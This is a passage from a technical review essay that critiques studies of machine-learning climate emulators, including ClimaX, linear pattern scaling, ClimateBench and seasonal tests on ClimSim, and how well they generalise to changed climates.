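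A constant prediction could even produce the same pattern of falling temperature errors and rising precipitation errors. As the climate warms, cold regions warm more than hot ones, which reduces the spread of temperatures across the globe. If that spread falls from 15 °C to 14 °C while the mean rises by 3 °C, the RMSE of an emulator that always predicts the old global mean falls by 4.5%, from 15 °C to $\sqrt{14^2 + 3^2}$, or 14.3 °C. If the contrast between wet and dry places and seasons grows by 5%, the precipitation error of the same kind of emulator rises by about 5%. These figures are invented and assume a single mean for the whole globe, but they show that error can fall slightly without successful extrapolation.

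Agana Navarro and colleagues acknowledge the high errors and attribute them partly to not tuning the emulators for each scenario. They chose not to because tuning could have masked differences in robustness. They also point out that the historical period has few data and little variation in emissions, so the emulators became "anchored" to a stable climate. They say they aimed to measure relative sensitivity under fixed settings, not to build the best emulator.

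Fixed settings don't guarantee a fair comparison, because the same settings can suit one architecture and not another. Relative sensitivity also means little for a model with almost no skill, such as the naive path predictor for self-driving cars.

A shortage of historical data also doesn't explain the size of the errors very well. In an earlier paper from the same group, *Do machine learning climate models work in changing climate dynamics?*, Navarro, Li and colleagues (2025) also trained emulators on 1850 to 2014 and tested them on 2015 to 2023. ClimaX's precipitation error for EC-Earth3 was 6% lower than in their own rerun of ClimateSet's standard test. If that rerun came close to Kaltenborn and colleagues' 0.218, the error was about 0.2. In the 2026 study, the error for the same ESM, training period and test years is 0.834. Both experiments used the same 165 years, so a lack of data can't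 account for the fourfold gap, though a different training setup or normalisation could.

### Were the test periods comparable?

Agana Navarro and colleagues suggest that temperature may be easier to emulate for 2015 to 2023 than for earlier decades, because it rose steadily instead of fluctuating. They could have measured the difference in difficulty by training the same architectures on part of each scenario and comparing the errors, as Stanley-Clamp and colleagues did with seasons.

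All three emulators were tested on the same data, so the differences between them are more informative than each one's change. But a period that is harder to predict can affect a skilful emulator differently from one whose predictions are nearly constant.

The ID test may also have been too easy. Emissions change slowly, so a held-out month from 1957 has almost the same inputs as the training months around it. A flexible network could use emissions to identify the year and memorise that it was unusually warm. This would help on held-out months from the same year but not on any month after 2014. Holding out whole decades would make such memorisation less useful. This would probably raise the ID error and so lower the measured degradation, with the largest effect on the network that had memorised the most.

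Calling 2015 to 2023 the recent climate is also a problem. ClimateSet contains simulations and no observations, and its historical simulations end in 2014, so the data for those nine years must come from a scenario simulation. The El Niños and droughts in the simulated years needn't match the real ones. These years are also the first nine of the 86 in a scenario simulation, so this test may overlap with one of the scenario tests.

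The source of the emission maps changes at the same point. Kaltenborn and colleagues had historical emissions for every year but future emissions only for every tenth year, so they interpolated the years between. Their historical and future data on open burning, such as forest fires, also come from different datasets. As a result, inputs that jumped from year to year change smoothly after 2014. This could make an emulator less accurate even if the climate stayed the same.

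Chance could also explain at least the smaller differences. Agana Navarro and colleagues report one error for each emulator in each test, with no range over repeated training runs. ClimaX had the largest percentage increase in all 12 comparisons in the table (two ESMs, three tests and two variables). This would be strong evidence against chance if the comparisons were independent, but they may come from only two trained copies of ClimaX, because one trained network can predict both variables and be used in all three tests.

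Random variation in the simulated weather also affects the errors. The nine-year test has only 108 months, so a few unusually wet years could easily shift an error by a percent or two. Kaltenborn and colleagues used a single run of each ESM, although modelling centres have run EC-Earth3 up to 97 times and MPI-ESM1-2-HR up to ten times under the same scenario. Repeating the tests on several of those runs would show how much the percentages vary by chance.

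### Contamination from pre-training

A test is contaminated if a model has already trained on the test data or very similar data. Agana Navarro and colleagues warn that developers often pre-train climate foundation models on simulations of future scenarios. Testing such a model on SSP5-8.5 then measures how well it reproduces a hot future it has trained on, not whether it can extrapolate to one. ClimaX doesn't have this problem, because Nguyen and colleagues left future scenarios out of its pre-training data to avoid leakage. But its five pre-training sources included MPI-ESM, so it had trained on the simulated past of one of the two ESMs, or of a close relative. EC-Earth3 was not among those sources.

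Agana Navarro and colleagues argue that this exposure makes ClimaX's results an optimistic upper bound, and they take the fact that it still degraded most as evidence that global attention is the cause. I think they have the direction of the bias backwards. Exposure to the simulated past should help most on a test about the past, and if it lowered the ID error more than the OOD error, it would make ClimaX's relative degradation larger. They say something similar elsewhere in the paper, that contamination may have exacerbated ClimaX's sensitivity.

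Comparing the two ESMs gives a rough check. If exposure mattered much, ClimaX's error should have been unusually low on MPI-ESM1-2-HR's historical climate and then risen unusually far. But its ID error for precipitation was higher for that ESM than for EC-Earth3 (0.834 against 0.793), and its error rose less in all three tests, for both variables. U-Net's and the ConvLSTM's precipitation errors also rose less for MPI-ESM1-2-HR, so the difference probably comes from the ESMs. One likely reason is that EC-Earth3 warms more for the same emissions.

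ClimaX also degraded most on EC-Earth3, whose simulations it had never seen. Contamination is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation, though two ESMs are too few to rule it out. An ESM's absence from the pre-training list doesn't fully rule out contamination either, because ESMs from different institutes can share components, as Kaltenborn and colleagues point out. For example, the Australian model ACCESS-CM2 uses the same atmospheric model as the British HadGEM3. A contamination check should therefore compare the ESMs' components as well as their names.

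### Different results with scenarios in the training data

The same group's 2025 paper also tested emulators on scenarios they hadn't been trained on. For five ESMs, it held out SSP1-2.6, SSP3-7.0 and SSP5-8.5 in turn and compared the errors with those on the standard SSP2-4.5 test. U-Net had the largest increases under SSP5-8.5. Its temperature errors rose by 28% to 69%, while ClimaX's changes ranged from −1% to +37% and the ConvLSTM's from −4% to +2%. U-Net's increase was larger than ClimaX's for every ESM, so local spatial priors don't reliably make an emulator more stable.

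The percentages also imply that ClimaX didn't always remain the most accurate emulator. In the table below, the figures for the other two scenarios are estimates, calculated by applying these percentages to the errors Kaltenborn and colleagues reported for the standard test.

| ESM and test scenario | U-Net | ConvLSTM | ClimaX |
|---|---|---|---|
| EC-Earth3, SSP2-4.5 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| EC-Earth3, SSP1-2.6 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
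| EC-Earth3, SSP5-8.5 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| MPI-ESM1-2-HR, SSP2-4.5 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| MPI-ESM1-2-HR, SSP1-2.6 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| MPI-ESM1-2-HR, SSP5-8.5 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.32 |

Under SSP5-8.5, ClimaX keeps its lead and U-Net falls from second to last. Under SSP1-2.6, the ConvLSTM goes from last to first, and for MPI-ESM1-2-HR the ranking reverses completely. Navarro and colleagues also report that the ConvLSTM did best on SSP1-2.6. As test scenarios, SSP1-2.6 and SSP5-8.5 lie at opposite edges of the training data. An agency that chose ClimaX for its score on a middle scenario could therefore have ended up with a less accurate emulator than the ConvLSTM if the world cut emissions quickly.

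These estimates are also limited because the 2025 paper leaves repeated training runs to future work and uses a held-out scenario as its baseline, not a strict in-distribution test. But its emulators probably had far more skill than those in the 2026 study, so changes in their ranking are more informative.

The ConvLSTM's stability probably has little to do with locality. The 2025 experiments used ClimateSet's version, which is actually a CNN-LSTM. It passes 20 small filters over each emission map, then averages each filter's output over the whole globe, leaving 20 numbers per month and no record of where the emissions were. A recurrent layer turns these into 25 numbers, and a linear layer turns those into all 27,648 outputs (two variables in 13,824 cells). The network is closer to linear pattern scaling than to a U-Net. It can't respond to a change in the location of aerosol pollution, which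 lowers its accuracy in the standard test but also gives it fewer ways to make errors in a new scenario.

ClimateSet's U-Net is also partly pre-trained, because it starts with an encoder that had learned to classify ImageNet photographs. ClimaX is also much larger, with 106.6 million parameters against U-Net's 18.3 million, according to *PEAR*. The 2025 paper includes a version of ClimaX with frozen attention layers, which might have shown whether fine-tuning damaged them. Under SSP5-8.5, the frozen version's temperature errors rose more than the fine-tuned version's for three ESMs and less for the other two, so freezing had no consistent effect.

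Two other results suggest that ClimaX's accuracy doesn't depend much on its pre-training. Nguyen and colleagues found that the same architecture trained from scratch predicted temperature almost as well on ClimateBench. The PEAR researchers report training all their ClimateSet emulators from scratch, with five random seeds each, and ClimaX still had the lowest overall error for 10 of 15 climate models. Their own transformer, which has only 4.3 million parameters and favors nearby points by restricting attention to local windows, beat U-Net for most of the 15. Training this transformer on data from 1850 to 2014, alongside versions of ClimaX with and without pre-trained weights, would help to show which of ClimaX's properties, if any, makes it less stable.

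## Linear emulators, deep emulators and noise in the climate record

Agana Navarro and colleagues compared three neural networks with one another but not with a linear emulator. On the ClimateBench benchmark, linear pattern scaling predicted local temperature and rainfall better than ClimaX in a scenario that neither had trained on. This could mean that simple emulators predict a changed climate better, but noise in the training simulations could also explain the result.

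### The ClimateBench task

ClimateBench uses simulations from the Norwegian model NorESM2-LM. For each year, an emulator receives global totals for cumulative carbon dioxide emissions since 1850 and that year's methane emissions, along with maps of sulphur dioxide and black carbon emissions. It must predict maps of mean temperature, the average gap between daily maximum and minimum temperature, mean precipitation, and heavy precipitation (the 90th percentile of daily amounts). Each map shows the change from the preindustrial climate, averaged over three runs.

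The training data cover 753 simulated years. They include the historical simulation, two variants of it (one with only greenhouse gases changing and one with only aerosols), and the scenarios SSP1-2.6, SSP3-7.0 and SSP5-8.5. The test uses only the years 2080 to 2100 of SSP2-4.5, because earlier years of that scenario are too similar to the training data.

The main regional score first averages each grid cell over the 21 test years, then compares the maps:

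$$\text{NRMSE} = \frac{\sqrt{\langle(\hat y - y)^2\rangle}}{|\langle y\rangle|}$$

Here $\hat y$ and $y$ are the predicted and simulated 21-year averages, and the angle brackets denote area-weighted averages over the globe. The denominator is the average global change, which is small for precipitation because some regions get wetter and others drier. A precipitation score above 1 therefore doesn't mean that an emulator is worse than a constant prediction.

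SSP2-4.5 lies between the training scenarios, so the test mostly measures interpolation. *ClimateBench v2.0* (Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues, 2026) states that emulators of this kind can only interpolate within the range of climates simulated by the model they imitate. Researchers still use the same test for newer deep emulators. *Spatiotemporal Pyramid Flow Matching for Climate Emulation* (2025), for example, trains on the historical period, SSP1-2.6 and SSP5-8.5, and tests on SSP2-4.5.

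ClimateBench also lacks a standard in-distribution test, since its protocol doesn't set aside any data from the training scenarios. Its scores can rank emulators on the new scenario, but they can't show how much less accurate each one is there than on the training scenarios.

### A linear emulator against ClimaX

The two regressions of linear pattern scaling, one global and one local, combine into a single formula for each grid cell:

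$$\hat y_{ij} = w_{ij}w\,x + (w_{ij}b + b_{ij})$$

As before, $x$ is cumulative carbon dioxide emissions. Suppose the globe warms by 0.45 °C for every trillion tonnes, and a grid cell in Siberia warms 1.8 times as fast as the globe. The emulator then adds 0.81 °C there for each trillion tonnes, regardless of changes in methane or aerosols and how quickly the emissions occur.

An earlier version of pattern scaling had already done well on ClimateBench, but it took the test scenario's true global temperature as an input, while the other emulators used only emissions. Later papers therefore continued to cite deep learning as the best method. Lütjens and colleagues removed pattern scaling's advantage by predicting global temperature from emissions. The table gives the regional scores, where lower is better.

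| Emulator | Parameters | Temperature | Daily temperature range | Precipitation | Heavy precipitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pattern scaling | 27,700 | 0.0786 | 8.02 | 1.87 | 2.25 |
| ClimaX | 108 million | 0.085 | 6.69 | 2.19 | 2.68 |
| CNN-LSTM | 365,000 | 0.107 | 9.92 | 2.13 | 2.61 |
| Random forest | 47,500 | 0.108 | 9.20 | 2.52 | 2.68 |

The linear emulator beat ClimaX on three of the four variables, with errors 8% lower for temperature, 15% lower for precipitation and 16% lower for heavy precipitation. ClimaX did better on the fourth, daily temperature range, which depends strongly on aerosols, and on the global averages of both precipitation variables. ClimateBench reports a regional, a global and a combined score for each variable, and each emulator won six of the twelve scores.

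The temperature result is not very surprising, because warming is close to proportional to cumulative carbon dioxide emissions. Rainfall depends on emissions in a more complicated way, so a flexible emulator should have had an advantage in predicting it.

Noise in the test data probably doesn't explain the precipitation result, since on average it adds the same amount to every emulator's squared error. In the table's units, the three test runs have a standard deviation of 1.35 for regional precipitation, so averaging them leaves noise of about $1.35/\sqrt{3} = 0.78$. Subtracting the square of this from the squared errors would lower the linear emulator's score to 1.70 and ClimaX's to 2.05, which leaves the order unchanged. Noise in the training data is a bigger problem, because a flexible emulator can learn it.

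### Fifty simulations per scenario

To measure the effect of training noise, Lütjens and colleagues needed many more than three runs per scenario. They used MPI-ESM1.2-LR, a German model with 50 runs for the historical period and for each of the four scenarios, and followed these steps:

1. Choose $n$ of the 50 runs at random and average them for each training scenario.
2. Train the linear emulator and the CNN-LSTM on these averages.
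3. Test both on SSP2-4.5 for 2080 to 2100, using the average of all 50 runs as the target.
4. Repeat with 20 random choices of runs for each $n$, training the network from 20 different random starts each time.

The procedure required 8,400 trained networks. The target in step 3 contains little noise, so changes in the scores come almost entirely from the training data.

With three training runs, as in ClimateBench, the linear emulator predicted regional precipitation more accurately than the neural network. The two were about equally accurate with six runs, and the network was more accurate with more than six. With 50 runs, the network's error was 0.0748 mm a day, against 0.0785 for the linear emulator. The linear emulator predicted temperature more accurately throughout, although the gap narrowed slightly as the number of runs grew. With 50 runs, its error was 0.0989 °C, against 0.135 °C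 for the network.

The network also scored better on precipitation for at least one of the random sets of three runs. A different emulator could therefore have scored best on ClimateBench if the benchmark had used three other runs of NorESM2-LM.

The network's final lead on precipitation is only 0.0037 mm a day, or about 1.4 mm a year, which would give a flood-planning agency little reason to choose one emulator over the other. The comparison is also flawed. Lütjens and colleagues didn't tune the network's settings, which probably made it less accurate, but they stopped training when its error on the test data stopped improving, which probably helped it.

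The CNN-LSTM's lead doesn't prove that rainfall requires a nonlinear emulator, because the network receives methane, aerosols and ten years of history, while the linear emulator receives only cumulative carbon dioxide. A linear regression on all of the network's inputs would help separate the benefit of more information from that of a more flexible function. The experiment also didn't include ClimaX, so we don't know whether ClimaX would overtake the linear emulator with more training runs.

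### How a network learns slow fluctuations

Yearly noise is fairly easy to ignore, because a smooth curve passes between an unusually wet year and an unusually dry one. Fluctuations that last for decades are harder to separate from the effect of emissions. Cumulative emissions rise every year in most scenarios, so each decade has its own range of input values. If the 1990s happen to be wet in the training runs, the data look the same as if that level of emissions caused extra rain. A flexible network can fit the wet decade, which a straight line through the whole record can't do.

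Lütjens and colleagues demonstrated this with a toy climate that has a single temperature $T$ and a rainfall-like variable $y$:

$$dT = \frac{rX + \lambda T}{C}\,dt + \sigma\,dW, \qquad y = 0.48\,T^2$$

$X$ is the cumulative emissions of an imaginary greenhouse gas, and $r$ sets how strongly it warms the climate. The feedback $\lambda$ is negative and pulls the temperature back towards its starting value. $C$ is the heat capacity of a 150-metre layer of ocean, and $dW$ is an independent random push at each step. The ocean accumulates these pushes, and with these values a disturbance takes about ten years to fade to a third of its size. An average over 250 years of such fluctuations is therefore only about as precise as an average of a dozen independent values.

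The researchers fitted a small neural network and a straight line to thousands of training sets from this model, then compared the fits with the model's noise-free response. They tuned the network, penalised large weights and used separate validation data to decide when to stop training. When the training data were averaged over only two runs, the network still filtered out the fast noise but kept some of the slow noise.

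Let $f$ be the true response to emissions and $\hat f_n$ an emulator trained on an average of $n$ runs. Its expected squared error, over all the sets of runs it could have trained on, has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-\hat f_n)^2\big] = \underbrace{\big(f-\mathbb{E}[\hat f_n]\big)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f_n-\mathbb{E}[\hat f_n])^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}$$

Bias is the error that would remain after averaging the predictions of emulators trained on many different sets of runs. Variance is how much the predictions change from one set to another. In the toy climate, a straight line has a large bias because the true response is curved, and more runs don't reduce that bias. The network has a small bias but a large variance, which shrinks as averaging removes the noise.

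Averaging $n$ independent runs divides the variance of the noise by $n$. If an emulator's own variance falls in the same proportion, its squared error is $B + v/n$, where $B$ is the squared bias and $v$ is the variance with one run. The linear emulator and the network are then equally accurate at

$$n^* = \frac{v_{\text{net}}-v_{\text{lin}}}{B_{\text{lin}}-B_{\text{net}}}$$

In this invented example, the linear emulator has $B = 1.0$ and $v = 0.4$, and the network has $B = 0.8$ and $v = 1.6$, so $n^* = 6$.

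| Training runs | Squared error, linear | Squared error, network |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| 50 | 1.01 | 0.83 |

In the toy climate, the linear emulator and the network performed equally well at about three runs. This number depends on how noisy the variable is and how nonlinear its response is, so six runs is not a general threshold. If the true response is almost linear, $B_{\text{lin}}$ is close to zero and the network may never match the linear emulator. This could explain the temperature result.

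### The same shift with a different winner

The 50-run experiment used the same training and test scenarios with three runs as with 50, so the distribution shift didn't change, but the ranking for precipitation reversed. The linear emulator's lead with three runs therefore came from learning less noise, and isn't evidence that it was more robust to distribution shift.

An ID test could help tell the two explanations apart. Suppose that, after training on three runs, the linear emulator has an error of 0.09 on held-out runs of a training scenario and 0.10 on a new scenario, while the network's errors are 0.10 and 0.11. The linear emulator is more accurate by the same amount on both, so the new scenario doesn't explain its lead. If it were less accurate than the network on the training scenario but more accurate on the new one, that would be better evidence that it copes with the shift.

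The same problem could affect the historical-only test of ClimaX, since ClimateSet has only one run per climate model and the effect of emissions is weaker in the past than in most future scenarios. A flexible emulator trained on that record may learn decades of chance variation, much as an image classifier can memorise wrong labels. Lütjens and colleagues expect many of their results to apply to ClimateSet, but they left that comparison to future work because they found ClimateSet's published results weren't reproducible at the time.

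### Where linear scaling fails

Linear pattern scaling assumes that a given amount of global warming always produces the same local change. Giani, Fiore and colleagues (2024), in *Origin and Limits of Invariant Warming Patterns in Climate Models*, explain why this works for temperature in most standard scenarios. In the simplest version of their theory, each region $i$ has its own heat capacity $C_i$ and feedback $\lambda_i$, and all regions receive the same forcing $R(t)$:

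$$C_i\frac{dT_i}{dt} = R(t) + \lambda_i T_i$$

If the forcing grows exponentially, as $R_0e^{t/\tau_0}$, the solution is

$$T_i(t) = \frac{R_0\,e^{t/\tau_0}}{C_i/\tau_0 - \lambda_i}$$

Every region warms at the same exponential rate, so the ratio of local to global warming is constant. With their parameter values and $\tau_0 = 50$ years, land warms about 1.9 times as much as the global average, and the high-latitude ocean about 0.4 times as much. The standard scenarios roughly meet the theory's conditions, except in the Arctic and in regions where aerosols matter. This may be why nonlinear emulators have improved so little on linear ones.

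Temperature overshoot, in which the climate warms past a target and later cools, changes the relationship between regional and global temperature because regions respond at different speeds. In an idealised example from Giani and colleagues, the forcing peaks and then declines, so global warming passes 2 °C once on the way up and again on the way down. The high-latitude ocean has warmed by 0.5 °C the first time and 1.5 °C the second, because it keeps absorbing heat after the forcing peaks. Linear pattern scaling predicts 0.8 °C both times. This is conditional shift for an emulator whose only input is global temperature, because the same input corresponds to different regional warming.

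Aerosols cause a similar failure because they cool some regions more than others, and countries reach their peak emissions at different times. The assumption of linear feedbacks fails in the Arctic. As sea ice melts, it exposes darker ocean that absorbs more sunlight, and the extra warming per degree of global warming depends on how much ice is left. By the end of another of Giani and colleagues' idealised simulations, this produced an error of more than 5 °C in the Arctic.

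*On the theory and optimal design of emulators for climate impact assessment* (Womack, 2026) illustrates these failures with simulations from a full climate model. An emulator trained on the historical period and SSP5-8.5 made errors over northern North America in 2100 when tested on SSP1-1.9, an overshoot scenario. One trained only on the historical period made errors over India and Southeast Asia in 2050 under SSP3-7.0, because it had no information about aerosols.

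The overshoot failure comes from ignoring history, so an emulator can avoid it and still be linear. A response function $G(s)$ describes how much a unit of forcing still affects the temperature $s$ years later. The emulator adds up the effects of all past forcing:

$$T(t) = \int_0^t G(t-s)\,F(s)\,ds$$

In Womack's experiments, emulators based on response functions outperformed pattern scaling in every scenario tested. However, those experiments used highly simplified climate models, and a linear response function can't represent a nonlinear process such as the loss of sea ice.

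A deep emulator may also fail in these ways. The CNN-LSTM has a ten-year memory, but the high-latitude ocean in Giani and colleagues' example takes about 280 years to adjust. *Score-based generative emulation of impact-relevant Earth system model outputs* (2025) describes a deep emulator that generates realistic variability from a pattern-scaled temperature map. Two scenarios with the same global temperature therefore give it the same input, even if their aerosols or past warming differ. *Optimal scenario design for climate emulation* (2026) reports lower errors for individual forcing agents when emulators are trained on specially designed scenarios.

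The second version of ClimateBench tests models well beyond interpolation. Watson-Parris and colleagues include tests on past climates, such as the last ice age, and on the future climates of existing ESMs, which data-driven models must predict from historical data alone. They require several runs from each model so that they can score the range of its predictions as well as the average. Another test uses real observations since 2015, which the developers of data-driven models may not use for training. Internal variability strongly affects such a short record, so Watson-Parris and colleagues treat agreement with the observations as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a projection to 2050.

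## Seasons as a test for emulators of small-scale physics

An emulator of small-scale physics works on single columns of air inside a climate model, unlike linear pattern scaling and ClimaX. Its developers can't test it on columns of air from 2080 either. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues suggest training the emulator on one season and testing it on another instead, which requires no new data.

### A measurable shift since 1979

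They measure the difference between two sets of atmospheric data with energy distance. It compares the typical gap between points from different datasets with the typical gap between points from the same one:

$$\text{ED}(F,G) = 2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert Y-Y'\rVert$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the distribution $F$, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are independent draws from $G$. The energy distance is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose that months in one decade are equally likely to be 0 °C or 1 °C warmer than a baseline, and months in a later decade are equally likely to be 1 °C or 2 °C warmer. Two independently drawn months differ by 1 °C on average if they come from different decades and by 0.5 °C if they come from the same decade, so the energy distance is 2 × 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1. If the later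 months were 3 °C or 4 °C warmer, it would be 5. With several variables, energy distance also responds to changes in how they vary together.

Stanley-Clamp and colleagues applied it to monthly data from ERA5, a reanalysis, for 1979 to 2025. They used surface temperature, rainfall, the total water vapour in the air, and the height at which pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, which rises as the air below warms. Averaging over the globe gave four numbers for each month. They then compared 1979–1988 with each later period using a permutation test:

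1. Calculate the distance between the two periods.
2. Pool the months and split them at random into two equal groups.
3. Calculate the distance between these groups, and repeat with 1,000 random splits.
4. Count how many random splits give a distance at least as large as the real one.

If four of the 1,000 splits do, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(1,000 + 1), or about 0.005. The p-values fell as the later period got further from 1979–1988, and two other distance measures showed the same trend.

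A falling p-value shows growing confidence that the distributions differ, not necessarily a growing difference. Neighbouring months also tend to be alike, which can make the p-values too small. The larger problem for emulators is that the test uses global averages. A warming of 1 °C is large compared with the usual year-to-year variation in global temperature, but small compared with the swings in a single column of air. The test is good evidence that the climate has shifted, but it doesn't show how far the inputs to a column emulator have moved.

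### Emergent constraints

The idea of using seasons comes from research on emergent constraints, which Williamson, Thackeray and colleagues (2020) review in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities*. ESMs disagree about many features of the future climate. An emergent constraint is a relationship, across many ESMs, between one of these features and something scientists can observe today. If the ESMs that simulate a larger value of the observable also predict a larger future change, measuring the observable in the real world narrows the range of plausible predictions.

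A well-known example is snow albedo feedback, in which warming melts snow and exposes darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight and causes further warming. Hall and Qu, in *Using the current seasonal cycle to constrain snow albedo feedback*, measured how much the northern land surface darkens per degree of warming in 17 climate models. The models' values differed threefold for warming over the coming centuries, and by a similar amount for warming from April to May in today's climate. The two values had a correlation of 0.92 across models, with a slope close to one. Satellite data could therefore show which models had an unrealistic feedback, and most of the 17 did. Williamson and colleagues report that the relationship has held across three generations of models.

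Hall and Qu think the seasonal test works because snow responds quickly, so it retreats each spring in much the same way as it does over a century of warming. Clouds and turbulence respond even faster, so seasons are a plausible test for emulators of small-scale physics. Seasons would be a poor test for anything that depends on the deep ocean, which responds slowly.

Emergent constraints can also fail. Williamson and colleagues warn that a search through enough variables will find some relationships by chance, that every current model may lack the same process, and that the real climate may pass a tipping point. Hall and Qu also compared a physical process in spring with the same process under climate change, while a seasonal test of emulators compares an emulator's errors under one shift with its errors under another. The success of the snow example therefore doesn't establish that the seasonal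 test works.

### Two hundred small networks

To check the seasonal test directly, Stanley-Clamp and colleagues chose 200 random combinations of settings for a simple neural network, including its width, depth and learning rate. The task was to predict the logarithm of monthly rainfall at a location from the other three variables at the same location. They trained a network with each combination of settings twice, on different data:

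| Shift | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal | One season, 1979–2025 | Opposite season, 1979–2025 |
| Climate | All months, 1979–1988 | All months, 2019–2025 |

They did this separately for the tropics and mid-latitudes of each hemisphere, and excluded networks that fit their training data unusually badly. In three of the four regions, settings with a lower error in the opposite season also had a significantly lower error in the later climate.

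This result links one OOD test to another. It doesn't show that ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy, or that the seasonal test reveals anything an ordinary ID test would miss. Some settings produce better networks, which would have lower errors on all three tests. Boglioni and colleagues addressed this problem in language models by predicting each OOD score from the ID score and correlating the residuals. The same calculation here would show whether an agency that already knew the ID errors would learn anything more from the seasonal ones.

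The researchers attribute the weak result in the fourth region to a climate shift too small to separate good settings from bad ones, so the correlation depended mostly on chance. They argue that developers can anticipate this by dividing each network's test error by its training error and checking how much the ratio varies between networks. But calculating that ratio for the climate shift requires data from the later climate, so nobody can do it for 2080. Too small a shift may be less of a problem by then, since most scenarios bring more warming than occurred between the 1980s and the 2020s.

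The check also used very simple models. Rainfall depends on winds and other conditions that the networks didn't receive, so the seasonal shift was probably more of a conditional shift for them than for an emulator with fuller inputs.

### Training on one season of ClimSim

The main experiment used ClimSim, a dataset from a climate model that runs a small, detailed cloud simulation inside each of its 384 grid columns. An emulator learns to predict the cloud simulation's effect over one 20-minute step. In the version used here, the emulator takes 1,399 numbers describing the column and its recent history and outputs 308 numbers.

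Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Crowdsourcing the Frontier* that the ten simulated years share one present-day climate, and sea surface temperatures follow the same cycle every year. ClimSim's usual test is therefore in-distribution. About 700 teams competed in 2024 to build the most accurate emulator on this test, for a share of $50,000.

Stanley-Clamp and colleagues compared seven architectures: one from each of the five winning teams, an earlier U-Net, and a small network with one hidden layer. They trained each architecture separately on every season in four regions, with three random seeds, which gave 336 models. They then tested every model on the other three seasons in its region, which gave 1,008 results under distribution shift. They scored each result by its error ratio, which is the model's error divided by that of the same architecture trained on the test season.

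Error ratios generally grew with the energy distance between the training and test seasons. The correlation between distance and the logarithm of the error ratio was between 0.45 and 0.57 in each region. A correlation of 0.5 means that distance accounts for about a quarter of the variation, so it predicts the error ratio only roughly. The correlation was weaker, at 0.21, for models trained on September to November, and their rank correlation was not significant.

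Stanley-Clamp and colleagues conclude that no current emulator has learned the physics well enough to generalise beyond its training distribution. Their experiment does not support so broad a conclusion, because its emulators were trained on one season in one region, while the competition's were trained on the whole globe in every season. An emulator trained only on European winters may do badly in a European summer, but one also trained on Spanish summers and the tropics is much more likely to do well in a warmer Europe.

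### Were the most accurate architectures the most robust?

Lin and colleagues compared six of the seven architectures on ClimSim's ordinary test, using the same training settings. Squeezeformer, which combines convolution with attention, was clearly the most accurate, the Pao Model was clearly the least accurate, and the other four were close together. The table shows these results alongside the correlations between distance and error ratio from the seasonal experiment.

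| Architecture | Accuracy on the ordinary test | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeezeformer | Best | 0.525 | 0.531 |
| Encoder-decoder LSTM | Middle | 0.543 | 0.484 |
| ConvNeXt | Middle | 0.465 | 0.385 |
| ResLSTM | Middle | 0.367 | 0.370 |
| U-Net | Middle | 0.340 | 0.339 |
| Pao Model | Worst | 0.475 | 0.493 |
| One hidden layer | Not compared | 0.481 | 0.491 |

The correlations for the best and worst architectures are similar, so there is no sign that accuracy was associated with either robustness or fragility. But the correlations don't show which architectures are more robust, because they measure how consistently errors grow with distance, not how much. An architecture whose error ratio rises steadily from 1.00 to 1.05 would have a correlation close to 1, while one whose ratio jumps erratically between 1.5 and 3 would have a lower correlation despite being far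 less robust.

The table also doesn't use comparable sets of results for every model. Judging by the number of results behind each correlation, Squeezeformer and the Pao Model have none from the southern mid-latitudes, and ResLSTM has only a few.

In a conference poster, Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and Posner state that robustness "seems to be architecture agnostic". If that is right, it would support choosing an architecture by its ID accuracy. Suppose every architecture has an error ratio of 1.3 from winter to summer, meaning that its summer error after training on winter is 1.3 times its summer error after training on summer. The architectures would then rank the same on summer whichever of the two seasons they were trained on, even though all of them do worse after training on winter. Publishing each architecture's ID and OOD errors side by side would settle the question, and the 336 models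 already provide the data.

The same poster states that models with higher ID accuracy degrade faster. That finding comes from the smaller comparison of radiation models and doesn't apply to the competition architectures.

### When a larger distance did less harm

Energy distance treats all variables alike, whether or not they matter for the task. Emulators trained on winter or summer predicted radiation better in spring than in autumn, although spring was further from the training season by energy distance. For winter-trained emulators, the difference came mainly from the infrared radiation that reaches the ground, which depends on the temperature and humidity of the air. Early spring is still cold and dry, like winter, while autumn keeps some of summer's heat and moisture. For summer-trained emulators, the difference came from the sunlight that the surface absorbs. Incoming sunlight is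 more like summer's in spring than in autumn.

Stanley-Clamp and colleagues also found error ratios below 1, mainly for changes in the amount of cloud in the lower atmosphere. Emulators trained on autumn predicted these changes in summer better than emulators trained on summer did. Autumn provided better training data because its values covered most of the summer values and included more extremes.

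Energy distance is the same from autumn to summer as from summer to autumn, but an emulator trained on a wide range of conditions generalizes more easily to a narrower range inside it than one trained on the narrower range generalizes to the wider one. Warming adds conditions beyond the present range, so a seasonal test that moves to a narrower range will probably underestimate how hard it is to generalize to a warmer climate. Training on the cooler season and testing on the warmer one is a better match.

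### Conditions that no season contains

The record contains many examples of every season, and a developer would normally train the final emulator on all seasons. This leaves no unseen season on which to test it. The seasonal test can help developers choose an architecture, but the emulator used in the climate model will have been trained on different data from the emulators that were tested.

The seasonal test is also likely to be too hard in the mid-latitudes and too easy in the tropics. In the mid-latitudes, the difference between winter and summer is far larger than the warming expected this century, and other regions already provide examples of a warmer climate, so an emulator could fail the test and still work well in 2080. Seasons in the tropics are mild, but the hottest and wettest tropical columns of 2080 may have no equivalent anywhere in today's climate.

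Seasons also differ from global warming in what they change. The sun is higher in summer than in winter, but its height on a given date will be almost the same in 2080 as it is now. Carbon dioxide will be higher in 2080, so a column with the same temperature, humidity and cloud will emit and absorb infrared radiation differently. ClimSim's inputs include methane, ozone and nitrous oxide but not carbon dioxide, so for these emulators the difference is conditional shift, which testing across seasons can't reveal.

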